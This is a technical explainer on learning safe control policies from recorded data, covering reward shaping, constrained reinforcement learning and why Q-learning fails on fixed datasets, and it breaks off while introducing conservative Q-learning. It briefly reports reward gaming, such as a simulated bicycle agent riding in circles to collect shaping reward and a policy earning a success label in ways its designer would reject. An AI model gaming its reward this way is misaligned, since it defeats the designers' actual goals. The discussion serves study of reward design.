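# Learning safe control policies from demonstrations with offline reinforcement learning, and when it should follow reward shaping

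## Policies, rewards, demonstrations and recorded data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by maximising a numerical reward. The agent usually learns by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns only from a fixed record of earlier behaviour, which may come from people, hand-written controllers or other programs. Engineers often propose offline learning as the next step when a task has become too complex for them to guide the agent by adding hints to the reward. Whether it is a good next step depends on how much of the designer's work the recorded data can replace, and on whether the resulting controller is safe to run.

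We can introduce the terms with a small drone that must land on a pad without crashing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, lists drones among the machines that cannot be allowed unrestricted trial and error. A drone cannot keep hitting obstacles, entering forbidden airspace or draining its battery to learn what happens.

### The landing problem

The state describes the drone's situation at one moment. If the drone moves only in a vertical plane, six numbers are enough: horizontal position, height, tilt, and the rate at which each of these changes. *Offline Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Optimization* (2025) uses a simulated four-rotor drone with six state variables and two control inputs, and adds an unknown external force. An action is one setting of the controls. A policy, written π, is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each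 possible action.

Researchers call this set-up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This assumption often fails for real drones, because their sensors miss things such as a gust of wind. The policy then has to work from incomplete observations, and sometimes from a history of them.

After each action the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, here one attempt at landing. Most methods multiply a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If the drone receives a reward of 1 for touching down intact and 0 at every other step, and γ is 0.99, a landing after 100 steps is worth about 0.37 and a landing after 200 steps about 0.13, so discounting favors landing sooner.

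The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. It obeys the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that the policy takes there, and E is an average over the possible random outcomes. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what the policy does next. If hovering level one metre above the pad has a value of 0.95, then an action that reliably brings the drone there but earns no immediate reward has a value of 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94.

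The equation matters for recorded data because it lets an algorithm learn from single steps. One state, one action, one reward and one next state are enough to correct an estimate, whether or not the flight they came from ended well. Given good estimates, the agent can improve its policy by picking the action with the highest Q-value in each state. (That innocent-looking choice of the highest value is where ordinary methods go wrong on a fixed dataset, as a later case shows.)

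### Rewards and records

A reward of 1 for an intact landing and nothing otherwise is a sparse reward. It is easy to write down but hard to learn from, because an untrained drone may never land intact by accident and so may never receive a reward above zero. A dense reward adds intermediate rewards, such as a small bonus for each metre of progress towards the pad. Adding them is called reward shaping. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, offers both kinds for its simulated robots, but all of its benchmark environments are configured with dense rewards. When a robot must push a box to a goal, for example, the dense reward has one term for moving the robot closer to the box and another for moving the box closer to the goal. Each such term is the designer's guess about how to do the task, and a wrong guess can teach the wrong behaviour. The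 next section covers the theory of which shaping terms are harmless.

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions, for example from a human pilot who lands a drone by remote control. The policy that produced a dataset is called its behaviour policy, and it is often a mixture of several policies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists expert trajectories, random behaviour, logs from working controllers and human decisions of mixed quality as possible contents of a dataset.

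A pilot's log does not normally contain rewards, so someone has to write a reward function and apply it to each step of the log. With a sparse reward, this can be as simple as marking which flights ended with the drone intact on the pad. Demonstrations can therefore save the designer from writing reward terms that hint at how to land, but someone still has to define what counts as a landing.

### Four ways to train the drone

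The main options differ in the data they need and in whether a policy that has learned nothing yet ever gets to fly.

| Method | Data | Reward labels | Does an untrained policy act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online reinforcement learning | The drone's own attempts, gathered as it learns | Needed | Yes |
| Behavioural cloning | Recorded states and actions, preferably from a good pilot | Not needed | No |
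| Offline reinforcement learning | Recorded states, actions, rewards and next states, of any quality | Needed | No |
| Offline learning, then online fine-tuning | A recorded dataset, then the drone's own attempts | Needed for the drone's own attempts, and for the recorded data unless the first stage is cloning | No, but a partly trained one does |

In online reinforcement learning, the drone flies with its current policy, the algorithm updates the policy from the results, and the loop repeats. Many algorithms also store old flights in a replay buffer and reuse them while collecting new ones. To avoid real crashes, the loop is usually run in a simulator. Ray and colleagues observe that simulators made most of the successes of reinforcement learning possible, but many problems lack a simulator accurate enough for the learned behaviour to work in reality.

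Behavioural cloning trains a policy on the pilot's log to predict the pilot's action from the state, just as an image classifier is trained to predict a label from a picture. It does not use rewards, so it cannot distinguish good landings from bad ones, and the policy learns to copy both.

The clone's errors can also build up over a flight. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial that much of the later literature follows, gives the standard result. If the clone errs with probability ε on the states in its training data, and a flight lasts H steps, the best general upper bound on the expected number of mistakes grows with H²ε. If the drone could fly its own policy during training and an expert supplied the correct action for every state it reached, the bound would grow only with Hε. For a flight of 200 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand,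 H²ε is 40 and Hε is 0.2. These bounds describe the worst case, and a clone may do far better in practice.

The cause is distribution shift, the difference between the situations in the data and those the learned policy leads to. A good pilot never tilts the drone sharply near the ground, so the log contains no example of recovering from such a tilt. One small mistake can put the cloned policy in that position, where nothing it has learned applies and further mistakes are likely.

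Offline reinforcement learning uses the same kind of log, with rewards attached, to look for the policy with the highest return, which need not resemble any one pilot's. Suppose one pilot approaches smoothly but lands the drone hard, while another approaches clumsily but lands gently. Because the Bellman equation works on single steps, an algorithm can in principle combine the first pilot's approach with the second pilot's touchdown, provided that the two sets of flights pass through similar states. Similarly, Levine and colleagues suggest that a robot that has cooked one soup with onions and meat, and another with carrots and cucumbers, could probably learn from those records to cook one with onions and carrots.

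Trying to beat the pilots makes distribution shift harder to avoid, because the drone must do something they did not do and the algorithm has to estimate the result without trying it. *Resilient UAV Trajectory Planning via Few-Shot Meta-Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies offline learning to drones, reports that a standard online algorithm generally fails when it has only a fixed dataset, partly because it overestimates the value of the actions it selects. The algorithm is also limited by the data's coverage, and may have no way to discover a good landing if no recorded flight comes near one. Levine and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming adequate data, and say in a footnote that they know of no useful condition under which a dataset would guarantee a near-optimal policy.

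The fourth option starts from recorded data and then lets the drone practise. Drone researchers already use versions of it. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) describes imitating experts as a common way to start reinforcement learning and substantially reduce the experience it needs. The same paper says that learned drone controllers are typically "trained offline" and stay fixed once deployed. Here "trained offline" means only that training stopped before deployment, so it includes controllers that learned by trial and error. This is a much weaker condition than learning from a fixed dataset.

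### From "batch" to "offline"

In the early 2000s, researchers called offline reinforcement learning "batch reinforcement learning". *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel, 2005) stated the problem in nearly its modern form. The learner receives only a set of recorded steps, without interacting with the system, and must produce a policy as close as possible to the best one. The paper made no particular assumption about how the steps were generated. Its algorithm, fitted Q iteration, built on earlier work by Ormoneit and Sen and turned the task into a series of ordinary prediction problems, each using the previous estimate of the Q-function to produce a better one. The word "batch" was ambiguous, because it also described methods that collect one batch of data, update the policy and then collect another. By 2012, researchers were distinguishing "pure" from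 "growing" batch learning. *Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) already used "offline setting" for the case with a single batch. Researchers still use the name and definition from the 2020 tutorial by Levine, Kumar, Tucker and Fu, which chose "offline" expressly to end the confusion and defined the problem around a static dataset and large neural networks.

### Safety as a limit on cost

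The sparse reward gives the drone no reason to abandon a landing rather than crash, because both score zero. Subtracting a penalty for crashing can fix this, but someone has to choose the size of the penalty. Ray and colleagues point out that no formula turns a desired level of safety into the right penalty before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns to accept crashes. If it is too large, the agent may not learn the task at all, because it can avoid the penalty by never taking off.

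The standard alternative is the constrained Markov decision process, which keeps safety out of the reward. Alongside the reward, each step carries a cost, for instance 1 if the drone hits something and 0 otherwise. The designer sets a cost limit κ, and the agent must solve

maximise E[return] subject to E[total cost] ≤ κ

where both averages run over the flights that the policy would produce. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this statement for the offline case, in which the algorithm must find such a policy from a static dataset. There can be several costs, each with a limit of its own.

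OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a benchmark by Ray and colleagues, explains the difference between ordinary and constrained reinforcement learning with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine in advance. In the constrained version, the designer fixes the acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate. This can greatly reduce performance. Ray and colleagues applied an adaptive fine of this kind to PPO, a widely used online algorithm, in 18 simulated environments. Its average excess over the cost limit fell to about 3 percent of the excess without the fine, and its average return fell to 24 percent of the return without it.

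Because the cost limit applies to an average, a policy can meet it and still crash. Suppose a fast landing earns more reward than a slow one but crashes 2 percent of the time, while the slow landing never crashes. If the limit is one crash per hundred landings, the best permitted policy chooses the fast landing at random half of the time. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* studies the general problem and proves that there is an optimal policy that needs only limited randomising, with at most one extra action for each constraint. A designer who finds such crashes unacceptable can instead limit the probability of a bad flight, the average cost of the worst few percent of flights, or the expected cost in every state.

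The designer also still has to write the cost function, and the agent has no reason to avoid a hazard that the function omits. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that constraints merely move the specification problem elsewhere. In reply, they conjecture that a cost carries over between tasks better than a reward does, since a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is doing.

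### Safety while learning and safety afterwards

A cost limit can apply to the finished policy, to every flight made during training, or to both. Ray and colleagues check the finished policy by comparing its average cost per episode with the limit. For training, they calculate a cost rate by dividing the total cost incurred by the number of steps taken. They concede that a run that alternates between very safe and very dangerous periods can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

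A policy that is safe at the end of training may have been unsafe during it. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization*, loosen the constraint early in training so that the agent explores more, then tighten it until the policy meets the limit. This is sensible in a simulator, but a real drone would crash during the early phase. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, described safety during training as an open problem. Their method overrides the agent when its intended action looks too dangerous, and it produced far fewer violations during training than standard methods did. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports no violations during training in the test environments where the behaviour with the highest reward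 was also safe.

Cloning and offline reinforcement learning avoid the problem of safety during learning because the drone stays on the ground while the algorithm works, and any crashes in the dataset have already happened. The finished policy may still be unsafe, and offline learning is at a disadvantage here because, unlike online learning, it doesn't test the policy in flight. Its safety estimates come from other pilots' flights and are subject to the same distribution shift as its estimates of return, so the first real landing is also the first direct test. Online fine-tuning can correct those estimates, but the drone makes its own mistakes in the process.

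## A bicycle that rode in circles: what reward shaping can and cannot supply

Engineers usually propose offline learning for tasks where reward shaping has failed, so it helps to know first what shaping can do. In *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues compare it to a trainer rewarding a dog for completing part of a task. The best-known failure of shaping involves a simulated bicycle.

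Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, used online reinforcement learning to teach an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. A reward for arriving would have been too sparse for an agent still learning to stay upright, so they rewarded it for riding towards the goal. In their first experiments, they did not penalise it for riding away.

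In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes the researchers' account. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. For about half of each circle it earned reward for getting closer to the goal, and for the other half it was not penalised for moving away.

Suppose that each step closer to the goal gives a reward of 1 and each step away gives 0. The shortest loop, one step forward and one step back, gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to where it started, so the agent can repeat it forever. A bicycle cannot easily reverse, which is presumably why this one rode in circles. Discounting limits the total reward but does not remove the problem. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, repeating the two-step loop forever is worth about 50, while a reward of 1 for reaching the goal is worth at most 1.

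### Paying for a change in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell published a remedy in 1999. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which should be higher for states closer to success. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

and the agent learns from the original reward plus F. Without discounting, γ is 1 and F is simply the change in potential. An agent that returns to its starting point has gained as much potential as it has lost, so the shaping rewards sum to zero over any loop.

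Klassen's slides contain an example without discounting, in which four positions lie in a row with the goal just beyond the last. Each step earns −1, except the step into the goal, which earns 100, so a direct ride from the first position earns 97. With a bonus of 3 for each of the three forward steps between positions, the direct ride earns 106. But a step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can always increase its total reward by making one more round trip before it finishes. If the designer instead gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still earns 2, but a step back earns −1 − 3 = −4. The round trip then earns −2, the same as in the original task.

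The general proof needs only a little algebra. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) from the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third, and so on down the line. After T steps, all that remains is

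γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). Shaping changes the return of every policy from s₀ by this same amount, so it cannot change which policy is best. Klassen points out that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal, since a policy that falls 0.1 short of the best under the shaped reward falls 0.1 short under the original one.

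Episodes that end need one more condition, a potential of zero in every terminal state. Otherwise, if an episode stops at step T, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains and depends on where the agent stopped. Suppose the designer of the landing drone gives a potential of 0.9 to every state near the pad, including those where the drone has crashed beside it. Crashing near the pad would then score better than staying away from it, although the original reward is zero in both cases.

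Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if a shaping reward does not have this form, it makes the wrong behaviour optimal for some choice of transition probabilities and original reward. *Inverse RL*, a set of lecture notes, states the result under the same condition, that the transitions can be anything. The form is therefore necessary for a guarantee that covers every task, but a particular task may tolerate other bonuses. For example, if the best policy beats every alternative by at least 10 and the bonuses can never add up to more than 1, they are harmless whatever their form. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

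### What the designer still has to find

The theorem holds for any potential, including one that rises as the bicycle gets further from the goal, so a designer who wants faster learning still has to find a good one. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the optimal value function V*(s), the highest expected return available from each state. With that potential, the agent only needs to look one step ahead, because the best action in any state has an expected shaped reward of exactly zero and every worse action has less. However, a designer would have to solve the task first to know V*.

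In practice the designer approximates it. Ng, Harada and Russell tested their method on a grid where each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. Their potential was the negative of the distance to the goal in moves, divided by 0.8, which roughly estimates the return from each square. In a harder version the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential depended on how many it had already collected. This is easy enough on a grid, but the designer has to know the subgoals and their order. Suay, Brys and colleagues (2015) warn in *Reward Shaping by Demonstration* that having so many potentials to choose from can itself confuse a designer.

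Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two agents that use Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the Q-function from single steps. One receives the shaping reward. The other receives only the original reward, but starts with Φ(s) added to all its Q-values in each state s. Wiewiora proved that, given the same experience, the two agents make identical updates. They also choose actions with identical probabilities if their choice depends only on the differences between Q-values, as in almost all methods. A potential is therefore an initial guess at the values, which experience gradually corrects.

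Poor initial Q-values can make learning much slower. Wiewiora cites earlier results for tasks in which the agent has to reach a goal as quickly as possible. If the initial Q-values are too low, the time needed to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. That time grows only polynomially if the values are too high and actions have predictable results. The initial values don't change the optimal policy, but an agent that needs exponential time may never find it.

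A good potential is harder to write when the state is a camera image. If the state includes a bicycle's position, a designer can easily define the potential by the distance to the goal, but no obvious formula turns pixels into a measure of progress. In a simulator, the designer can read the positions of objects directly, even if the policy receives only images. On a real robot, someone has to measure those positions or train a model to estimate them, and the theorem doesn't help with either.

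Potential-based shaping also does not make exploration safe. The theorem compares the returns of policies, so it puts no limit on what the agent tries before it finds a good one. A sensible potential may still help. For example, if an agent is learning to balance a pole on a cart, a potential that falls as the pole tilts can teach it that tipping is bad before it has dropped the pole many times. But the agent still has to tilt the pole to learn this, and a real drone learning the same way might crash.

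Potential-based shaping is harmless because it doesn't change which policies are optimal, but for the same reason it can't repair a bad reward. If the original reward makes a fast, occasionally fatal landing optimal, that landing is still optimal after shaping. Even specialists often design bad rewards. Knox, Allievi and colleagues, in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied eight simple checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them.

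### Building the potential from demonstrations

If a potential is hard to write, an expert's behaviour might supply one. Schaal's *Learning From Demonstration* had already investigated an early version of this idea, using demonstrations to prime the Q-function, the value function or the policy. In 2015, Brys and colleagues turned demonstrations into a potential as the theorem defines it.

Their potential depends on the action as well as the state, an extension that Wiewiora and others had introduced in 2003. To calculate Φ(s, a), the algorithm searches the demonstrations for steps in which the expert took action a, and measures how similar the expert's state s_d was to s:

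similarity = exp(−‖s − s_d‖² / 2σ)

The potential is the highest similarity found. It is 1 if the expert took that action in exactly that state, and it falls towards 0 as the states become less alike. Brys and colleagues picture it as a landscape with mountain ranges along the demonstrated paths and flat plains elsewhere. They scale each state variable to run from 0 to 1, and the designer chooses σ, which sets how far each recorded step's influence extends. They use a σ of 0.2 for balancing a pole on a cart, so a state that differs from the expert's by half the range of one variable still has a similarity of about 0.54.

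The pole-task experiment compared four methods: ordinary reinforcement learning, a decision tree that copied the demonstrations, HAT (an earlier method that uses such a classifier to guide reinforcement learning), and the new shaping method. The demonstrator was another trained agent that behaved nearly optimally apart from 5 percent random moves. With a demonstration of 128 steps, shaping made learning much faster than ordinary reinforcement learning. It also reached nearly optimal policies with demonstrations orders of magnitude shorter than the decision tree needed.

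With the longest demonstrations, of up to 4,096 steps, the order reversed and both the decision tree and HAT did better. Brys and colleagues explain that the tree smooths out the demonstrator's random moves, whereas their potential rewards imitation of every recorded step, so the errors accumulate. In a version of Super Mario, shaping with a single demonstration by a mediocre agent still gave much faster learning than reinforcement learning alone. Poor demonstrations can lower the final quality of a policy learned by behavioural cloning, but Brys and colleagues argue that they cannot do so with shaping, because the original reward still determines which policy is optimal.

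Later work changed how the potential is built. *Learning from demonstration for shaping through inverse reinforcement learning* (Suay, Brys and colleagues, 2016) infers a reward function from the demonstrations and then uses it for shaping. The paper reports better results than earlier methods in a two-dimensional maze and in Mario, where the state has 27 dimensions. *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) uses videos of people running, such as those on YouTube, to guide a simulated two-legged body. These videos do not record the runners' muscle commands, so this kind of shaping can use demonstrations without recorded actions.

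Koprulu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis*, address a weakness of earlier potentials, which relied on hand-designed measures of distance. Two states can be numerically close and yet many steps apart, for example when a wall separates them. Their framework replaces the hand-designed distance with one learned from data, as follows:

1. From a broad collection of earlier experience, which need not include the new task, the algorithm learns to estimate how quickly the agent can get from one state to another nearby. In experiments with pushing a puck, "nearby" meant up to 0.1 metres.
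2. An expert provides a few demonstrations of the new task. Each state in a demonstration receives a value of γ^k, where k is the number of steps from there to the goal. With γ at 0.99, a state 40 steps from the goal has a value of about 0.67.
3. For any state s, the algorithm looks for the demonstrated state within reach that has the best combination of being quick to get to from s and close to the goal. The sum of the two values is the potential of s. If no demonstration is within reach, the potential is zero.

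The agent then learns online from the shaping reward and a sparse reward of 1 for success. Koprulu and colleagues report that agents learned substantially faster this way, including when the demonstrations were poor or the earlier experience came from an environment with different dynamics. Because the potential requires only the expert's states, a person could demonstrate pushing an object by hand instead of operating the robot.

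This removes most of the guesswork from choosing the potential, but in the experiments the earlier experience came from extensive online exploration. That exploration may be worthwhile when the same experience serves many later tasks. The agent still has to practise each new task, with no assurance that it will do so safely.

### The argument for going offline

Quessy, Richardson and East (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, call offline reinforcement learning "a logical next step" when a task is too complex to learn from reward shaping alone. Their argument has roughly these premises:

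1. Complex real tasks rarely have a simple dense reward. People usually judge them by success or failure, such as whether an aerial robot landed or crashed.
2. A reward for success alone provides little guidance, so the agent needs more experience and more exploration.
3. Shaping provides guidance, but only for the task at hand, and designers have found it ineffective in tasks with complicated states such as images.
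4. To learn efficiently, the agent therefore needs more information about the task from some other source.
5. Demonstrations can supply that information.

The third premise is a little too strong if it covers potentials built from demonstrations, since designers do not have to write those by hand. Otherwise the premises are plausible, and they are good reasons to use demonstrations. They do not show that the agent should learn offline, since an online learner can use demonstrations too.

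Offline learning directly addresses the second premise, because recorded data can replace exploration. Suppose one recorded flight ends in a good landing after 100 steps, and a person labels the last step with a reward of 1. The Bellman equation passes value back along the flight, so with γ at 0.99 the state one step earlier is worth 0.99 and the one before that about 0.98. One label thus gives a graded measure of progress along the whole flight. The algorithm estimates from data the same kind of value function that the designer of a potential has to guess, though the estimate may be unreliable for states unlike those in the recorded flights.

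Someone still has to provide the label. Quessy and colleagues use a reward of 0 when the agent arrives within a fixed distance of a chosen goal state and −1 at every other step, so a person has to choose the goal and the distance. The method also requires knowing which recorded states violated a safety constraint. When the states are images, the system has to recognise success and danger from pixels, and Quessy and colleagues train a separate neural network for each.

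A defender of offline learning can reply that a plain success label may be enough once demonstrations have supplied the rest. Brys and colleagues make this point about their own method. They argue that even when an informative reward is hard to define for a complex task, one can often write a very sparse signal for reaching the goal or for making the task impossible to complete. This seems right for many tasks. Someone who can't write a formula for progress towards a good landing can still watch a recording and say whether the drone landed. The argument is weaker when success is a matter of degree, or when a policy can earn the label in a way that its designer would reject, such as landing on the pad after flying through a crowd. A later section examines evidence that offline algorithms can sometimes learn good behaviour even from wrong labels.

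Obtaining the data is the harder problem. Quessy and colleagues want a dataset that contains demonstrations of both reaching the goal and violating the constraints, because the agent has to learn where the dangerous states begin. For a real drone, this means that someone has to crash it on purpose or find records of crashes. They list three sources that earlier researchers used: hand-written controllers, human users, and controllers trained online with reward shaping. The third source still requires someone to shape a reward and an agent to explore, so offline learning only moves the problem to an earlier stage. All three sources also require a person to supply task-specific knowledge, which was the objection to shaping. Quessy and colleagues recognise this difficulty and spend much of the paper testing whether an agent can generate the data by exploring without a task reward.

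Their proposal also goes beyond offline learning. They use the dataset to train an initial policy and to estimate a safe set, the states from which the agent can reasonably expect to finish the task without violating a constraint. The agent then improves online while trying to stay within the safe set. They therefore recommend following shaping with offline learning and then restricted online practice, the safety of which depends on both the safe set and the policy.

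### Other next steps

An online learner can also use the same demonstrations directly. Koprulu and colleagues describe several methods that put them into the agent's replay buffer, and some of these methods also pre-train the policy by behavioural cloning. The agent sees examples of success from the start, so it does not have to find the goal by chance. Like any online learner, it can correct its overestimates by trying the actions, but it makes real mistakes in the process. Smart and Kaelbling combined the two approaches as early as 2002. As Brys and colleagues describe their method, a demonstrator controls the system while the agent learns passively, and then the agent takes over and continues to learn.

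Inverse reinforcement learning is meant for tasks whose reward nobody can write down. It infers a reward function from demonstrations, assuming the expert acted to maximise it, and the agent then uses that function to find a policy. The theorem on potentials shows that a reward R and its shaped version R + F have the same optimal policies, so nobody can tell from an expert's optimal behaviour which of the two the expert had in mind. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* provides a way to assess whether such ambiguity matters for a given use. The ambiguity between R and R + F is harmless if the inferred reward is used only to compute an optimal policy for the same task.

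Learning from preferences requires even less of people. They compare two attempts and say which is better, and an algorithm fits a reward function to their answers. This suits tasks that people can judge but cannot perform, such as an acrobatic manoeuvre that no available pilot can fly. Like inverse reinforcement learning, it replaces the work of writing a reward but leaves open how the agent will learn from it. Both methods compete only in part with offline learning, which replaces exploration, because an engineer could apply the learned reward to recorded data and train offline.

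A better online algorithm can sometimes make shaping unnecessary. About twenty years after the circling bicycle, Le and Chung trained a single agent to balance a simulated bicycle and steer it to a target, using more advanced algorithms and no shaping. The simulated bicycle could fall any number of times without harm, so they had little reason to avoid exploration.

On this evidence, offline reinforcement learning is a natural successor to shaping only when exploration is dangerous or expensive, the existing records include successful behaviour, and someone can recognise success. A hospital with years of treatment records may meet all three conditions if its staff can agree on what counts as success. An engineer with a good simulator and a few demonstrations has less reason to stop the agent from practising, and can add the demonstrations to an online learner or use them to build a potential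 function for shaping.

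## Training a simulated robot from a fixed dataset: why ordinary Q-learning fails

Even with good records and a way to label success, an engineer can't expect a standard online algorithm to learn from those records. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) tried learning from fixed datasets with three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a flat running figure called HalfCheetah. They used DDPG, a common algorithm for continuous actions such as motor torques. DDPG trains two neural networks, a critic that estimates the Q-function and an actor, or policy, that learns to choose actions with high estimated Q-values.

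DDPG is an "off-policy" algorithm, meaning that it can learn from steps that a different policy took. In principle, then, it shouldn't matter who collected the data. To test this, the researchers let one DDPG agent act and trained a second, newly initialised agent on the first one's data. The second agent never acted during training. They compared three conditions:

- **Final buffer.** The first agent trained for a million steps, with a lot of random noise added to its actions for variety. The second agent then learned from everything the first had stored.
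- **Concurrent.** Both agents trained at the same time on the same growing store of data, but only the first one acted.
- **Imitation.** A fully trained agent served as the expert and recorded a million steps for the second agent.

The second agent did much worse than the first in all three conditions. The concurrent result is the most surprising because the gap was large in every trial, even though both agents ran the same algorithm on the same data. In the imitation condition, the second agent had only expert behaviour to learn from, but it soon came to prefer actions the expert did not take and failed to learn the task. Its value estimates also grew far beyond any return it could have earned.

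### How one wrong estimate spreads

Fujimoto and colleagues call the cause extrapolation error, meaning that the critic assigns unrealistic values to actions that are missing from the data. Suppose a robot can step in place, which earns a reward of 1 and leaves it in the same state. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, doing this forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The robot could also lunge forward, which would make it fall and earn nothing, but the dataset contains no lunges. The critic still estimates a value for lunging, say 20.

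Ordinary Q-learning then updates its estimates as follows:

1. It takes a recorded step from the dataset, in which the robot stepped in place, earned 1 and stayed in the same state.
2. It looks for the action with the highest estimated value in that next state, and finds lunging, at 20.
3. It calculates a training target of 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19.
4. It moves the estimate for stepping in place from 10 towards 19.

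The value of stepping in place is now wrong too, even though the data describe that action well. The error will then spread to the value of any recorded step that leads into this state.

An online learner would soon correct the mistake. It would lunge, fall and learn that lunging is worth 0. The next target for stepping in place would be 1 + 0.9 × 19 = 18.1, then about 17.3, and it would keep falling back toward 10. The overestimate would have been useful, because it led the agent to test something unfamiliar. An offline learner has no recorded lunge to learn from, so its estimate for lunging stays at 20.

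This can happen even if the critic does not overestimate values on average. If it had estimated 3 for lunging, the search for the highest value would not have selected that action. But a robot with several motors has a vast number of untried actions, and the search will find the ones that the critic overrates.

The estimates can also grow without limit, because a neural network that raises its estimate for one action tends to raise its estimates for similar ones. Suppose the estimate for lunging is always 1.2 times the estimate for stepping in place. Each new target for stepping is then 1 plus 1.08 times its current estimate, so the estimates keep increasing forever.

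This also helps explain the concurrent result. The two agents started with different networks and so overrated different actions. The acting agent tried the actions it overrated and recorded what happened, but it rarely tried the ones the other agent overrated.

A fixed dataset does not always cause this failure. In two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, Fujimoto and colleagues found that DDPG learned successfully from just 5,000 random steps, enough to cover most of what could happen. Similarly, *Bridging the Gap from Supervised Learning to Control* (Brandfonbrener, 2023) reports that TD3, an improved version of DDPG, usually beat three algorithms designed for offline learning when trained on data from agents that explored without a task reward. Success depends on whether the data cover the actions that the algorithm will evaluate. A later section describes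 how coverage enters the theoretical bounds.

### Keeping the policy near the data

The most direct repair is to stop the policy from choosing unfamiliar actions. If there are only a few possible actions, the algorithm can restrict the search for the highest value to those in the records:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), over actions a′ recorded in state s′

In the example, the only such action is stepping in place, so the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, which is correct. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that when actions have predictable results and the dataset consists of complete trajectories, this rule finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions. From any recorded state, that policy is at least as good as the one that produced the data. However, the rule cannot discover better actions that are missing from the dataset.

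With continuous actions, the same torque almost never appears twice, so the researchers' algorithm, BCQ, uses an approximation. It trains a generative model to propose actions like those in the data, samples ten proposals, adjusts each slightly and picks the one with the highest Q-value. BCQ behaves like cloning with one sample and no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning with unlimited samples and adjustments.

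BCQ also trains two critics and gives more weight to the lower estimate. If the critics estimated 20 and 8 for the same action, BCQ would use 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 20 = 11.

BCQ matched or beat the policy that collected the data in all three conditions. In a fourth, the data came from an expert that acted at random 30 percent of the time and had noise added to its other actions. BCQ did much better than this noisy expert, while cloning did poorly. With clean expert data, cloning did best.

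Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a much simpler change works about as well as more elaborate methods. Their algorithm, TD3+BC, adds a cloning term to TD3, so that the policy π maximises

E[λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²]

where a is the recorded action. The first term favours actions with high estimated values, and the second penalises distance from what the data show. The weight λ is 2.5 divided by the average size of the Q-values, so that the balance does not depend on the scale of the rewards.

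In the example, suppose that actions range from −1 (stepping in place) to 1 (lunging), and that the critic's estimates rise linearly from 10 to 20 over that range. Then λ is 0.25, and the best compromise is an action of about −0.4, which the critic values at about 13.1. The target becomes 12.8 instead of 19. If the estimate for lunging stays at 20, repeating the update brings the estimate for stepping in place to about 15, still well above the true value of 10. A penalty on distance therefore limits extrapolation error but does not remove it.

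### Lowering the values of unsupported actions

Pessimism is a different approach, which deliberately gives low values to actions that the data support poorly. The best-known example comes from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their method leaves the policy free but trains the critic to minimise

α · E[log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)] + ½ · E[(Q(s, a) − target)²]

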